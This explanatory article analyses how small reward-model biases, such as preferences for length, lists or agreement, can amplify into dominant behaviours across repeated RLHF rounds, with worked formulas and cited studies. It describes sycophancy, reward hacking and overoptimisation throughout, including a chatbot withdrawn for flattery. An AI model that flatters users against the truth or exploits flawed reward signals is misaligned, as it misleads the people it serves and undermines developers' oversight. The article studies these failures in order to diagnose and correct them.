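# How small reward model biases grow into strong behaviours over repeated rounds of training

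## Reward models, reward bias and repeated rounds of training

Developers build chatbots such as ChatGPT in stages. They first train a language model to predict text from a very large corpus, then adjust it so that people like its answers, usually through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare pairs of answers, a separate *reward model* learns from those comparisons to score any answer, and the developers train the language model to produce answers that score well. The scores only approximate human judgement, and they often include small *reward biases*, which are bonuses for traits that the designers did not mean to reward, such as length, agreement with the user or bullet points. Developers often repeat the whole cycle, with new comparisons drawn from the model they have just trained, so a slight bias can grow over several rounds, though labellers can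 also correct it in any of them.

If labellers choosing between two equally good answers pick the one with some trait 55% of the time, could the trained model end up showing that trait nearly always? Splits of this size appear in real data. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 comparisons from Skywork, a collection used to train many open reward models. When only one of the two answers used jargon, people had chosen it 54.4% of the time, and when only one used list formatting, they had chosen it 65.5% of the time.

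*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) considers a 51:49 split in preferences. In the limiting case, where training only maximises reward, the model gives the majority's answer every time, because a lead of any size is enough. Xiao, Li and colleagues call this disappearance of minority preferences *preference collapse*, and a perfectly accurate reward model does not prevent it. Actual training stops short of this limit by an amount that depends on the procedure.

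### One round of RLHF

Researchers call the language model in this setting a *policy* π, which is a probability distribution π(y | x) over responses y to a prompt x. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard recipe, which starts with a policy already trained on good example answers. Developers sample two responses from this policy for each prompt, and labellers mark the one they prefer.

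To get from choices to scores, most developers use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each response a score r, and makes the chance of winning a comparison depend only on the difference between two scores:

P(y₁ beats y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)]))

Under this formula, the score difference is the logarithm of the odds, ln(P / (1 − P)). A 55:45 preference corresponds to a difference of ln(55/45), or about 0.20, a 51:49 preference to 0.04, and a 90:10 preference to 2.2. Fitting the reward model means making the recorded choices as probable as possible under the formula, by minimising the average of −ln σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)). Here y⁺ is the response that the labeller chose, y⁻ is the other one, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). The key quantity for any one trait is the *reward gap*, δ, which is the average reward of responses with the trait minus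 that of responses without it, on the same prompts.

Next comes the training of the policy. The developers look for the π that maximises

average r(x, y) − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π_ref is the *reference policy*, normally the one that the round started from. KL divergence measures how far π has moved away from it (the average of ln[π/π_ref] over the new policy's own responses). The weight τ is the *KL coefficient*, and a smaller τ means stronger optimisation. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: the reward model is accurate only near the responses in its training data, and an unrestrained policy tends to collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. The problem has an exact solution, which the usual training algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), approaches in small steps:

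π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / τ)

So what matters for a trait is the ratio δ/τ, and a gap of 0.20 is neither small nor large until one knows τ. Developers have set it very low. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic, used 0.001. The KL divergence in their runs typically stayed below 100, so the penalty cost the policy at most about 0.1 points of reward, half of what a 55:45 preference is worth. They suspected that they could have done without it. (Notation is a trap in this literature. Rafailov and colleagues write β for τ, while Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, write β for 1/τ, so a large β means weak optimisation in one paper and strong optimisation in the other.)

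*Best-of-N*, the first of two common shortcuts, leaves the policy unchanged. It samples N responses to each prompt and keeps the one with the highest reward. Increasing N has a similar effect to lowering τ, and the resulting KL divergence is ln N − (N − 1)/N, or about 1.8 for N = 16 and 5.9 for N = 1,000. Experimenters like the method because it needs no training run.

*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) drops the separate reward model instead. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the exact solution above to express the reward in terms of the policy, as τ ln[π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)] plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when one subtracts two scores, which leaves a loss that developers can minimise directly on the comparisons:

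−ln σ( τ ln[π(y⁺ | x)/π_ref(y⁺ | x)] − τ ln[π(y⁻ | x)/π_ref(y⁻ | x)] )

DPO still passes a 55:45 preference in the labels on to the policy, because it assumes the Bradley–Terry formula and learns from the same labels.

### Where a reward bias comes from

Sometimes labellers actually favour the trait. Shapira and colleagues discuss this for *sycophancy*, which means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy or sound judgement. A labeller may choose the agreeable answer because it feels supportive, or because they share the user's mistake and the wrong answer looks right to them. In their analysis, the bias remains even with unlimited comparisons and a reward model flexible enough to fit them, because it is part of the preferences the model is fitted to. Users' ratings may carry the same preference. Lambert recounts in *Over-Optimization and RLHF’s Bad Reputation* that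 the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew for flattery in April 2025 had learned partly from thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Whether a shared taste, such as a liking for lists, counts as a bias depends on what the designers wanted.

In other cases the trait tends to accompany quality. Informative answers are often long, so a reward model can predict labellers' choices fairly well by giving credit for length, even if no labeller cares about it. Bharadwaj and colleagues had a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate one trait and leave the rest alone, then gave 100 such pairs per trait to human judges and to four reward models trained on the Skywork data. Across five traits (length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness), the presence of the trait had an average correlation of −0.12 with the human choice and +0.36 with the reward models' choice, so people mildly disliked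 the exaggerated traits while the reward models favoured them. The rewrites were artificial and may have made the traits easier for the judges to spot than they are in ordinary data, but that would not easily explain the difference in sign. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five strong, newer reward models and still found biases involving length, sycophancy and overconfidence, along with others towards the style of particular models and the order of the answers. They trace some of these biases to spurious correlations.

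The remaining source of bias is error in a reward model trained on a limited number of comparisons. Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024) point out in *RLHF Deciphered* that labelled pairs cover a minute fraction of possible prompts and responses. Many reward functions fit those pairs perfectly, and almost all of them are wrong on other prompts and responses. Such errors need not reflect anyone's taste, and could lead the reward model to favour a particular word in one training run and penalise it in the next.

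Whether fresh labels can correct a bias depends on its source. If the reward model overrates a particular word by accident, the new policy uses that word more often. Labellers then see it in the next batch and don't favour it, which gives the next reward model evidence against the bonus. If the labellers themselves favour a trait 55 times in 100, another hundred thousand labels will only make the estimate of that preference more precise. A trait that tends to accompany quality, such as length, is an intermediate case. Fresh labels keep crediting length as long as longer answers tend to be better. Once the policy starts to pad, the comparisons include long, empty answers, and the labels can separate length from quality.

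Even where a reward bonus for a trait can be corrected, evidence against it becomes scarce once the bonus has made the trait common. As Shapira and colleagues note for agreement, only pairs in which one response has the trait and the other lacks it can shift the reward gap. If a policy shows the trait in 99% of its responses, only about two in every hundred pairs sampled from it are of this kind.

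### Overoptimisation

*Overoptimisation* means training past the point where a higher reward model score still means better responses. The standard measurements come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), which used a large "gold" reward model in place of human labellers and trained smaller reward models on its labels. As the researchers optimised a policy against a smaller model, that model's score kept rising, but the gold score peaked and then fell. Overoptimisation also occurs with DPO. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) found that the same kind of curve fits policies trained without a separate reward model, and that smaller models rely more on simple features such as length.

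More labels move the peak further out, but slowly. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives a law in which the achievable improvement grows as √min(ln M, K), where M is the number of labelled comparisons and K is the KL divergence allowed for the policy. The useful K therefore grows with the logarithm of M, so each tenfold increase in labels extends it by roughly the same amount. With a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, the law accounted for 97 to 99% of the variation in the paper's results.

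Lambert distinguishes overoptimisation from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones. An overoptimised policy earns high reward on new prompts too, but the reward is a flawed measure of how good its responses are.

This makes reward bias harder to detect. Bai and colleagues looked for overoptimisation by splitting their comparisons in half, training a reward model on each half, and optimising a policy against only one of them. The two scores agreed early in training and then diverged, with the unused model giving the lower score. The method works well for errors peculiar to one half of the data, but a preference that the labellers hold is present in both halves, so both scores would rise together. Bai and colleagues warn that the two models may share failures. Gao and colleagues likewise say that their set-up leaves out any mismatch between the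 labels and what people intend. The best-known overoptimisation curves are therefore mostly evidence about faulty reward models, and provide little evidence about reward models that faithfully learn a preference their designers didn't want.

### How one round leads to the next

Developers can keep optimising against the same reward model. The labels and the reward gap then stay the same while the policy moves further from where it began, and it moves further still if the developers replace the reference policy with the latest policy. This is growth within one optimisation, however many times they restart the run. A single round with a small τ can take a trait from half of all responses to nearly all of them, so a strong habit in a finished model is not by itself evidence that anything accumulated from round to round.

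In *iterated RLHF*, by contrast, developers collect new responses from the latest policy in each *round*, have people label them, fit a new reward model and train a new policy. Bai and colleagues proposed this because their reward models were least reliable at high scores, where they had little data, and an optimised policy produces the high-scoring responses that were missing. They tested it with two runs on equal amounts of data, one using only comparisons from early models and the other also including comparisons from later ones. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture. Because crowdworkers had also supplied the labels, the test could not have exposed a bias that crowdworkers share.

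Gao and colleagues predict from their law that dividing the same total distance (measured as the square root of the KL divergence) into k rounds with fresh labels would raise the final gold score by an amount proportional to ln k, if the law's coefficients stay constant. The part of the loss that comes from selecting on noise would stay the same, and they expect features that merely correlate with quality to behave much like noise.

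Companies have run such rounds quickly. Both Anthropic and Meta, for its Llama 2 model, worked on a roughly weekly cycle, according to *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), and Meta kept its original 1.5 million open-source comparisons in the mix throughout. Details like that one may matter a good deal. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, list the choices that a developer faces at each round:

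- whether to fit the reward model to the newest comparisons, to all of them or to a sample from every round;
- whether to optimise against the newest reward model or combine it with earlier ones;
- whether to restart the policy from the original model, continue from the latest one or begin somewhere between.

Bai and colleagues restarted policy training in each round. If training instead continues from the previous round's policy, the new policy inherits its behaviours, and Wolf and colleagues warn that later rounds may fail to remove them.

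The last route is through training data and does not require a reward model. Developers train a model on another model's outputs, or on web text that earlier models wrote. If optimisation made a trait common in the earlier model, it is also common in these examples, and the next model starts with it. If that next model becomes a reference policy, the KL penalty preserves the trait by penalising moves away from it.

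Iterated RLHF and the reuse of outputs both form a loop in which a change in the model alters the data, and the data alter the next model. The *loop gain*, ρ, is the factor by which each round multiplies a small change. A change of one percentage point in how often a model answers with a list grows to 3.7 points after five rounds if ρ = 1.3, but shrinks to 0.17 points if ρ = 0.7.

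## How optimisation turns a small reward gap into a large shift in behaviour

The gain of the whole loop depends partly on how far a single optimisation moves the policy. Shapira and colleagues calculated this shift for sycophancy, but most of their results apply to any trait that a response has or lacks. They begin with a fixed reward and a perfectly optimised policy, then trace the reward back to the labels.

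### One optimisation against a fixed reward

With its normalising constant written out, the exact solution to the RLHF objective is

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/τ) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the average of exp(r/τ) over the reference policy's responses to the prompt. Optimisation therefore reweights the responses that the reference policy already produces, and the weights depend only on reward. Let g be any measurable property of a response, such as its length, or a marker that equals 1 if the response agrees with the user and 0 if it doesn't. The average of g under the new policy is the average of g · exp(r/τ) under the old one, divided by Z. Subtracting the old average of g leaves a covariance:

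new average of g − old average of g = Cov_ref(g, exp(r/τ)) / Z

The old policy's responses and their rewards are enough to predict how the policy changes. A trait becomes more common exactly when responses with it have a higher average weight than responses without it.

For a yes-or-no trait the formula simplifies. Let p be the share of the reference policy's responses that have the trait, m₁ the average of exp(r/τ) among those responses, and m₀ the same average among the others. Then

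new share − p = p(1 − p) · (m₁ − m₀) / Z, with Z = p·m₁ + (1 − p)·m₀

An equivalent form is easier to use: optimisation multiplies the trait's odds, p/(1 − p), by m₁/m₀.

The factor p(1 − p) is largest when half of the responses have the trait, and close to zero when almost all or almost none do. Shapira and colleagues infer that a base model has almost no sycophancy to amplify if it assigns high probability to the right answer whatever the user believes. This holds for moderate values of m₁/m₀, but a low base rate gives little protection against very strong optimisation. If 1% of responses have the trait, a ratio of 1.65 raises that share to only 1.6%, but a ratio of 1,000 raises it to 91%.

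When optimisation is weak (τ is large), exp(r/τ) is close to 1 + r/τ, and the shift is approximately

p(1 − p) · δ/τ

The direction of the shift in behaviour then depends only on the sign of the reward gap δ. This *mean-gap condition* is the most practical result in the paper, because anyone with a reward model and some sample responses can check it. In the paper's tests on open reward models, the sign of the measured gap predicted whether sycophancy rose or fell.

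The strength of optimisation depends on the scale of the rewards as well as on τ. Multiplying every reward by a constant c has the same effect as dividing τ by c, as Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) note in *Reward Bias Substitution*. Doubling all the rewards before training therefore doubles δ/τ for every bias, even though the ranking of responses stays the same.

Best-of-N works differently in this respect. Write U(y) for the fraction of the reference policy's responses that score no higher than y. A sampled response wins if none of the other N − 1 samples beats it, which has probability U(y)^(N−1), and this leads to

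new average of g − old average of g = N · Cov_ref(g, U^(N−1))

The formula is exact as long as there are no ties for the top score. Since U is a rank, rescaling the rewards changes nothing, so the gap's effect depends on its size relative to the spread of the scores. If the trait were the only thing that affected the score, best-of-16 would pick a response with the trait whenever at least one of the sixteen had it. A trait found in 10% of responses would then appear in 81% of the selected ones, whether the gap was 0.2 or 0.002. If other qualities spread the scores over several points, a gap of 0.2 hardly changes which response comes first.

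### Why strong optimisation can reverse the direction

As τ shrinks, the highest scores increasingly dominate an average of exp(r/τ), even if they are rare. Shapira and colleagues use this to construct a case in which the mean gap wrongly predicts whether agreement will rise or fall. For example, every agreeing response might score 1, while 99% of corrective responses score 0 and the remaining 1% (the excellent corrections) score 5. The average correction then scores 0.05, so the gap in favour of agreement is 0.95. If a policy initially agrees half the time, optimisation at τ = 2 raises agreement to 60%, as the gap would suggest. At τ = 0.5 it cuts agreement to 3%, because each excellent correction has a weight of about 22,000 and each agreeing response a weight of about 7.

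The example looks contrived, but a much milder difference between the groups is enough when the gap is small. If the scores in each group follow a normal distribution, with standard deviations s₁ (with the trait) and s₀ (without), the closed form gives

m₁/m₀ = exp( δ/τ + (s₁² − s₀²)/(2τ²) )

The gap's contribution grows as 1/τ and the spread's as 1/τ², so the spread eventually has the larger effect as τ falls. With δ = 0.20, s₁ = 0.9 and s₀ = 1.0, the trait becomes rarer than it was before optimisation once τ falls below about 0.47. Conversely, a trait that the reward model slightly dislikes on average can spread if its scores vary more. An audit that reports only the average gap could therefore get even the sign of the effect wrong when optimisation is strong.

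### From labels to the reward gap

Where does δ come from? Suppose that labellers' choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, and that a sufficiently flexible reward model learns from unlimited comparisons. The fitted difference between any two scores then equals the log-odds of the labellers' preference. Shapira and colleagues average these log-odds over mixed pairs, in which only one response has the trait, to define a *mixed-pair bias statistic*:

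B = average over mixed pairs of ln[ P(y₁ beats y₀) / P(y₀ beats y₁) ]

Here y₁ has the trait, y₀ does not, and both come from the reference policy. Under these assumptions B is equal to δ.

A majority preference for agreement among labellers is neither necessary nor sufficient for a positive reward gap B. Suppose that 90% of agreeing responses beat a correction 60% of the time, and that the other 10%, which perhaps endorse something dangerous, win only 1% of the time. Agreement then wins 54% of mixed pairs overall. But the log-odds are +0.41 for the first kind and −4.60 for the second, so B, their weighted average, is −0.09, and weak optimisation makes agreement rarer. The paper proves that this can happen however close to 100% the average win rate is. If the win rates are reversed, agreement loses 54% of its comparisons but B is +0.09. An overall split of 55:45 therefore implies a gap of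 0.20 only if the preference is about equally strong in every mixed pair.

B measures a preference for whatever the user believes, so it can be positive for prompts on both sides of a dispute. Balancing a dataset between political positions would not remove this bias. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the answers, since that person shares any mistake in the prompt.

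In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) used a language model to grade how agreeable responses were in three collections of human comparisons. In HH-RLHF, Anthropic's crowdworker data, the chosen response was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, with the rest tied. Without ties, the split was 59:41. It was also 59:41 in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote between two models' answers, but 52:48 in Community Alignment, which has annotators from five countries.

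A 55:45 preference is therefore realistic for agreement in general, but these are simple majorities, and in many pairs the user was right. On invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the more agreeable answer led by 23 percentage points in Chatbot Arena and 3 in HH-RLHF, and trailed by 2 in Community Alignment. In an earlier study, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tried to separate agreement from other qualities by describing 15,000 HH-RLHF pairs with 23 features. They found that any one feature, such as matching the user's beliefs, changed a response's chance of winning by at most about 6 percentage points, other things being equal.

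Real reward models don't fit the labels perfectly, and Shapira and colleagues give a bound for that case. If all the true and predicted win probabilities on mixed pairs lie between d and 1 − d, and the predictions are off by ε on average, then

δ ≥ B − ε / (d(1 − d))

The bound is weak for small biases. With probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9, a B of 0.20 guarantees a positive gap only if the average error is below 1.8 percentage points. The paper also gives a counterexample with four responses whose pairwise preferences no single set of scores can reproduce. In this example, B is +0.32, but the best-fitting Bradley–Terry rewards have a gap of −0.07. Measuring δ on the finished reward model is therefore safer than inferring it from the labels.

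### The same gap over several rounds

Shapira and colleagues analyse one optimisation, but their closed form also shows what happens when developers repeat it. The figures below are a derivation from that formula, not measurements. They assume that all responses with the trait earn the same reward, and likewise all responses without it. (The result would be the same if rewards varied within each group, provided that the two distributions had the same shape.)

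Suppose a trait starts at 10% and the labellers' preferences never change. Labels at 55:45 give δ ≈ 0.20. With τ = 0.4, each round multiplies the trait's odds by exp(0.20/0.4), or about 1.65. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) reports a search over τ from 0.2 to 0.5 for runs that periodically replace the reference policy with the latest model.

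| Rounds completed | Reference policy replaced by the latest model each round | Original reference policy kept |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 15.5% | 15.5% |
| 2 | 23% | 15.5% |
| 3 | 33% | 15.5% |
| 5 | 58% | 15.5% |
| 7 | 79% | 15.5% |
| 10 | 94% | 15.5% |

With the original reference policy, every round has the same target, so an exact optimiser returns to 15.5% each time. With a moving reference policy, each round applies the weight exp(r/τ) to a policy that already includes the weights from earlier rounds:

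π_n ∝ π_(n−1) · exp(r/τ) ∝ π_(n−2) · exp(2r/τ) ∝ … ∝ π_0 · exp(n·r/τ)

The last expression is also the solution for a single round with KL coefficient τ/n. Ten rounds at τ = 0.4 are equivalent to one round at τ = 0.04, so a developer who had chosen 0.04 would have reached 94% after the first round. The growth in the middle column therefore comes from accumulated optimisation pressure. It doesn't require the model's outputs to influence the labels, and would be the same if the developers had frozen the reward model after round one.

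Several groups have published versions of this result. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) calls the effect accumulated tilting and links it to reward hacking (earning high scores through flaws in the reward). Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards*, use the same effect to improve training on mathematics problems, where a program checks the answers. Their small model averaged 46.6% on five benchmarks when they kept updating the reference policy and 33.0% when they left it fixed. Whether accumulated pressure is harmful depends on the reward that accumulates. Ackermann and colleagues compared the two sides of the equivalence on a summarisation task. The reward model's scores roughly matched, but the true reward was higher with a moving reference policy.

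With a fixed reference policy and unchanging labels, an exact optimiser has a loop gain ρ of zero, because the result of one round has no influence on the next. With a moving reference policy, a small change in the frequency of a rare trait is multiplied by 1.65 each round. This factor falls as the trait spreads, reaching 1/1.65, or about 0.61, when nearly every response has it. The trait's frequency follows an S-shaped curve over the rounds, and the slow start could make the problem easy to miss in the first few.

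A behaviour that grows in the first round may shrink in later ones. In the example with rare, excellent corrections, repeated rounds at τ = 2 with a moving reference policy take agreement from 50% to 60%, then to 52%, 19% and 3%. The reward stays the same, but four rounds are equivalent to a single optimisation at τ = 0.5, where the excellent corrections dominate. Reweighting also can't produce a trait that the original policy never shows. For this reason, the theorem in *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* (2026) doesn't guarantee that repeated rounds will concentrate a policy on high-reward responses if those responses start with zero probability.

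Suppose instead that developers fit a new reward model each round. The exponent is then the sum of all the rewards so far, divided by τ. A taste that the labellers share adds 0.20 to the exponent each round, or 2.0 after ten rounds. Errors of the same typical size, but with a random sign each round, would add up to only about 0.6. Collecting more labels per round would shrink these errors further but not the shared taste, as *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) also points out.

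New labels reproduce the same reward only if the Bradley–Terry formula fits the labellers' preferences. If it doesn't, the best-fitting scores depend on which pairs of responses the labellers see, and therefore on the current policy. The reward gap could then grow or shrink from round to round, even if the labellers' preferences stay the same.

All this assumes exact optimisation. That and unlimited data are the paper's largest simplifications. Actual training uses limited computing power and a limited model, and it usually stops well before the optimum. At the KL coefficient of 0.001 that Bai and colleagues used, any trait with a gap of 0.20 would become practically universal in one round under the formula, but real runs don't go that far. The KL penalty may not be the reason, because taking a trait from 10% to 94% requires a KL divergence of only about 2 by the same formula, and Bai and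 colleagues reported divergences of up to about 100. Early stopping probably matters more, since the policy first learns traits with larger reward gaps, which produce stronger training signals.

### The smallest penalty that cancels the shift

Shapira and colleagues also ask how to stop optimisation from increasing agreement with false beliefs while changing as little else as possible. They require that the trained policy agree no more often than the reference policy on prompts that contain a false belief. Among the policies that satisfy this, they look for the one with the smallest KL divergence from the ordinary optimum π*.

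The KL divergence between two policies splits into a part for how often each one agrees and a part for how each distributes probability among its agreeing responses and among its corrective ones. The requirement concerns only the first part. The cheapest solution therefore leaves the proportions within each group alone and scales down all the agreeing responses by the same factor. Subtracting a constant λ from their reward does exactly that, because it multiplies their weight by exp(−λ/τ). The odds of agreement now change by a factor of exp(−λ/τ) · m₁/m₀ in place of m₁/m₀. Setting this to 1 gives

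λ = τ · ln(m₁/m₀)

or zero if m₁ is no larger than m₀, since optimisation then doesn't increase agreement to begin with.

In the worked example, m₁/m₀ equals exp(δ/τ), so the right penalty is δ, or 0.20, at any τ and in every round. When the two groups' scores have different shapes, the right penalty depends on τ. It is 0.79 at τ = 2 and zero at τ = 0.5 in the case with rare, excellent corrections. A developer who calibrates the penalty for one round and then changes the reference policy may therefore have the wrong value a few rounds later. The penalty also does not remove sycophancy already present in the reference policy.

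Computing a separate λ for every prompt would be impractical, so the paper also derives a version with one λ for all prompts that contain a false belief. The shared λ keeps the average rate of agreement at its old level, but agreement can still rise on some prompts if it falls on others.

Both versions need a reliable detector of agreement. Someone also has to know which prompts contain a false belief, or the penalty would discourage agreeing with users who are right. Users often imply their beliefs without stating them, and it is hard to tell a neutral answer from a mild endorsement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues built an automated grader that takes the validity of the user's claim into account, and it matched the majority human label on 92% of 299 examples. That is fairly good for measuring agreement on a fixed set of responses, but training against such a grader is harder because the policy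 can drift towards the kinds of agreement it misses.

Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with their penalty, but a similar one has reduced sycophancy in an experiment. In *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, Papadatos and Freedman (2024) trained a small classifier to score sycophancy from a reward model's internal activations, and subtracted a multiple of that score from the reward. They tested this on requests for feedback on poems that the user claimed to like or dislike. As N increased up to 32, best-of-N made the feedback more sycophantic with the original reward and less sycophantic with the corrected one. They caution that such classifiers can be brittle. Best-of-32 is also mild optimisation compared with a full training run.

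Even an accurate penalty can correct one trait and worsen others. Lamparth and colleagues added a length penalty while training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model against a reward model. Responses became shorter, as intended, but the model also became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions, and neither of these two problems appeared in training without the penalty. The correction that Shapira and colleagues derive is minimal in KL divergence. This limits the total change in the policy but does not guarantee that every other trait stays the same.

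## When repeated retraining settles and when it does not

The calculations so far held the labellers' preferences fixed. But a deployed model can change the data its developers collect next, because it supplies the responses that labellers compare and may gradually alter what users expect from an answer. *Performative prediction* is the theory of models whose use changes the data on which developers later train and judge them. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021) proved that repeated retraining of such a model settles down under certain conditions.

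Their first example is a bank that charges high interest to applicants whom its model rates as risky. The high interest makes those applicants more likely to default, which helps make the prediction true. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also called *Performative Prediction*, add an example of the opposite effect, in which a navigation service predicts light traffic on a road, so drivers switch to it and the road fills up. A language model's habits could feed back in either direction, since users who see many long answers might come to expect them or tire of them.

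### Stable models and optimal models

Write θ for a model's parameters. The *distribution map* D(θ) gives the distribution of data that results from putting that model into use. Developers don't know this map, but they can sample from it by deploying a model and collecting data. The basic theory also assumes that the map has no memory, so deploying the same model twice produces the same data. Retraining then follows a simple rule, which Perdomo and colleagues call *repeated risk minimisation*:

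θ_(t+1) = the θ with the lowest average loss on data from D(θ_t)

A model is *performatively stable* if retraining on the data it induces leaves it unchanged, because no other model has a lower loss on that same data. It is *performatively optimal* if no other model would have a lower loss when each model is evaluated on the data it would itself induce.

A biased coin shows the difference between a stable forecast and an optimal one (the numbers here are one instance of a formula in the paper). Suppose that a coin lands heads 60% of the time when nobody publishes a forecast, and that each percentage point by which a published forecast exceeds 50% raises the true chance by 0.3 points. A forecaster who fits the original data publishes 60%, which moves the true chance to 63%. The next forecast is 63%, which moves the chance to 63.9%, and the process settles at the stable forecast of 64.3%, which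 equals the true chance it produces. The optimal forecast, judged by squared error, is 75%. The coin then lands heads only 67.5% of the time, but a more lopsided coin is easier to predict, and this reduces the squared error by more than the overestimate adds.

A model can predict well by fitting the current data better or by pushing the data towards something easier to fit. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call the first *learning* and the second *steering*. Neither term implies that the result is good for anyone. For instance, a performatively optimal reward model might lead the policy to produce pairs of responses in which the labellers' choice is obvious.

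### The loop gain and the total drift

The convergence theorem has three conditions. Perdomo and colleagues write β and γ for the constants that appear here as L and μ.

- **Sensitivity.** If two models differ by a distance d, the data they induce differ by at most εd. The paper measures the difference between two datasets by the earth mover's distance, which is the least average distance that one would have to move the points of one to turn it into the other.
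- **Smoothness.** Moving a data point by one unit changes the gradient of the loss by at most L.
- **Strong convexity.** The loss curves upwards everywhere with a curvature of at least μ, so it has a single, well-defined minimum.

Together they limit how far a difference between two models can survive one retraining. If the models differ by d, their data differ by at most εd, and the gradients of the two losses by at most Lεd. With a curvature of at least μ, a shift of that size in the gradient moves the minimum by at most Lεd/μ. The loop gain is therefore at most

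ρ = εL/μ

and if ε is below μ/L, then ρ is below 1. Retraining then converges to a unique stable model from any starting point, and the remaining distance shrinks by a factor of at least 1/ρ each round.

A bound on the total drift follows. If the first retraining moves the model by s, the second moves it by at most ρs, the third by at most ρ²s, and so on. The sum of this series is at most

total drift ≤ s / (1 − ρ)

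A first step of 0.1 can therefore lead to a total drift of at most 0.2 if ρ = 0.5, and at most 1.0 if ρ = 0.9. There is no bound if ρ is 1 or more. The bound cannot be tightened, because in one of the paper's examples, where retraining takes θ to 1 + εθ, every step is exactly ρ times the one before. The table shows the drift in such a loop after a first step of 0.1.

| Rounds completed | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 | ρ = 1.0 | ρ = 1.1 |
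|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 0.19 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.65 | 1.00 | 1.59 |
| Eventually | 0.20 | 1.00 | no limit | no limit |

The last three columns look similar for the first few rounds, although only one of these loops will settle. A developer with only three or four rounds of data would learn more from the ratio of successive steps than from the total drift so far, though that ratio would be hard to estimate if each step were noisy.

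A loop gain close to 1 also magnifies a steady push, such as a taste that labellers share, much more than it magnifies random errors. In the same linear loop with ρ = 0.9, a constant push of 0.1 per round eventually shifts the model by 1.0, ten times the size of the push. Independent random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1 scatter the model around its resting point with a standard deviation of only 0.23.

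The sign of the feedback also matters, which ρ does not reflect. If labellers react against a habit, each step partly reverses the one before. With a first step of 0.1 and a feedback of −0.5, the model moves to 0.1, back to 0.05, up to 0.075, and settles at 0.067, which is less than the first step alone. If labellers react more strongly, with a feedback of −1.1, the model overshoots and swings from one side to the other by a growing amount.

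### What fails when a condition fails

Perdomo and colleagues give a counterexample for each condition. In the simplest, the outcome is 1 when the forecast is below one half and 0 otherwise. An arbitrarily small change in the forecast can reverse the data, so no finite ε exists. Retraining alternates between 1 and 0 forever, and no forecast is stable. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount that in the 1950s the economists Grunberg and Modigliani, and separately Simon, showed that if the outcome depends continuously on the published forecast, there is always a forecast that comes true. Continuity does not ensure that retraining will reach that forecast.

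If ε is finite but too large, a stable model may exist, but retraining moves away from it. In the example where retraining takes θ to 1 + εθ, the stable point is −10 when ε is 1.1. A model that starts at zero goes to 1, then 2.1, then 3.31, and keeps increasing.

Strong convexity matters because small changes in the data can move the minimum of a flat loss a long way. The counterexample uses a loss that is a straight line in θ, with θ restricted to the range from −1 to 1. The best θ is always at one end of the range, and each deployment tilts the line the other way, so the model jumps between the two ends even when ε is tiny. The Bradley–Terry loss can become nearly this flat. As a trait spreads from 50% to 99% of responses, the pairs that can shift its reward gap become scarce, and the loss becomes about 25 times flatter in that direction. A few odd labels can then change the fitted gap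 considerably. Adding a penalty on large parameters restores some curvature, and Perdomo and colleagues show that this can make retraining converge again, though with a slightly worse fit.

Without smoothness, the gradient can jump when the data change slightly. In the paper's example, a loss with a sharp corner again makes the model alternate between two distant values for any ε above zero.

These examples prove that the conditions are tight in the worst case, but a particular loop may settle without meeting them. In the paper's simulation, a bank repeatedly retrained its classifier on about 18,000 credit applicants, who altered three of their ten recorded features to look safer. When the bank updated its model by one gradient step per round, the process converged for small values of ε and diverged for large ones, although none of the values tested met the theorem's condition for that procedure.

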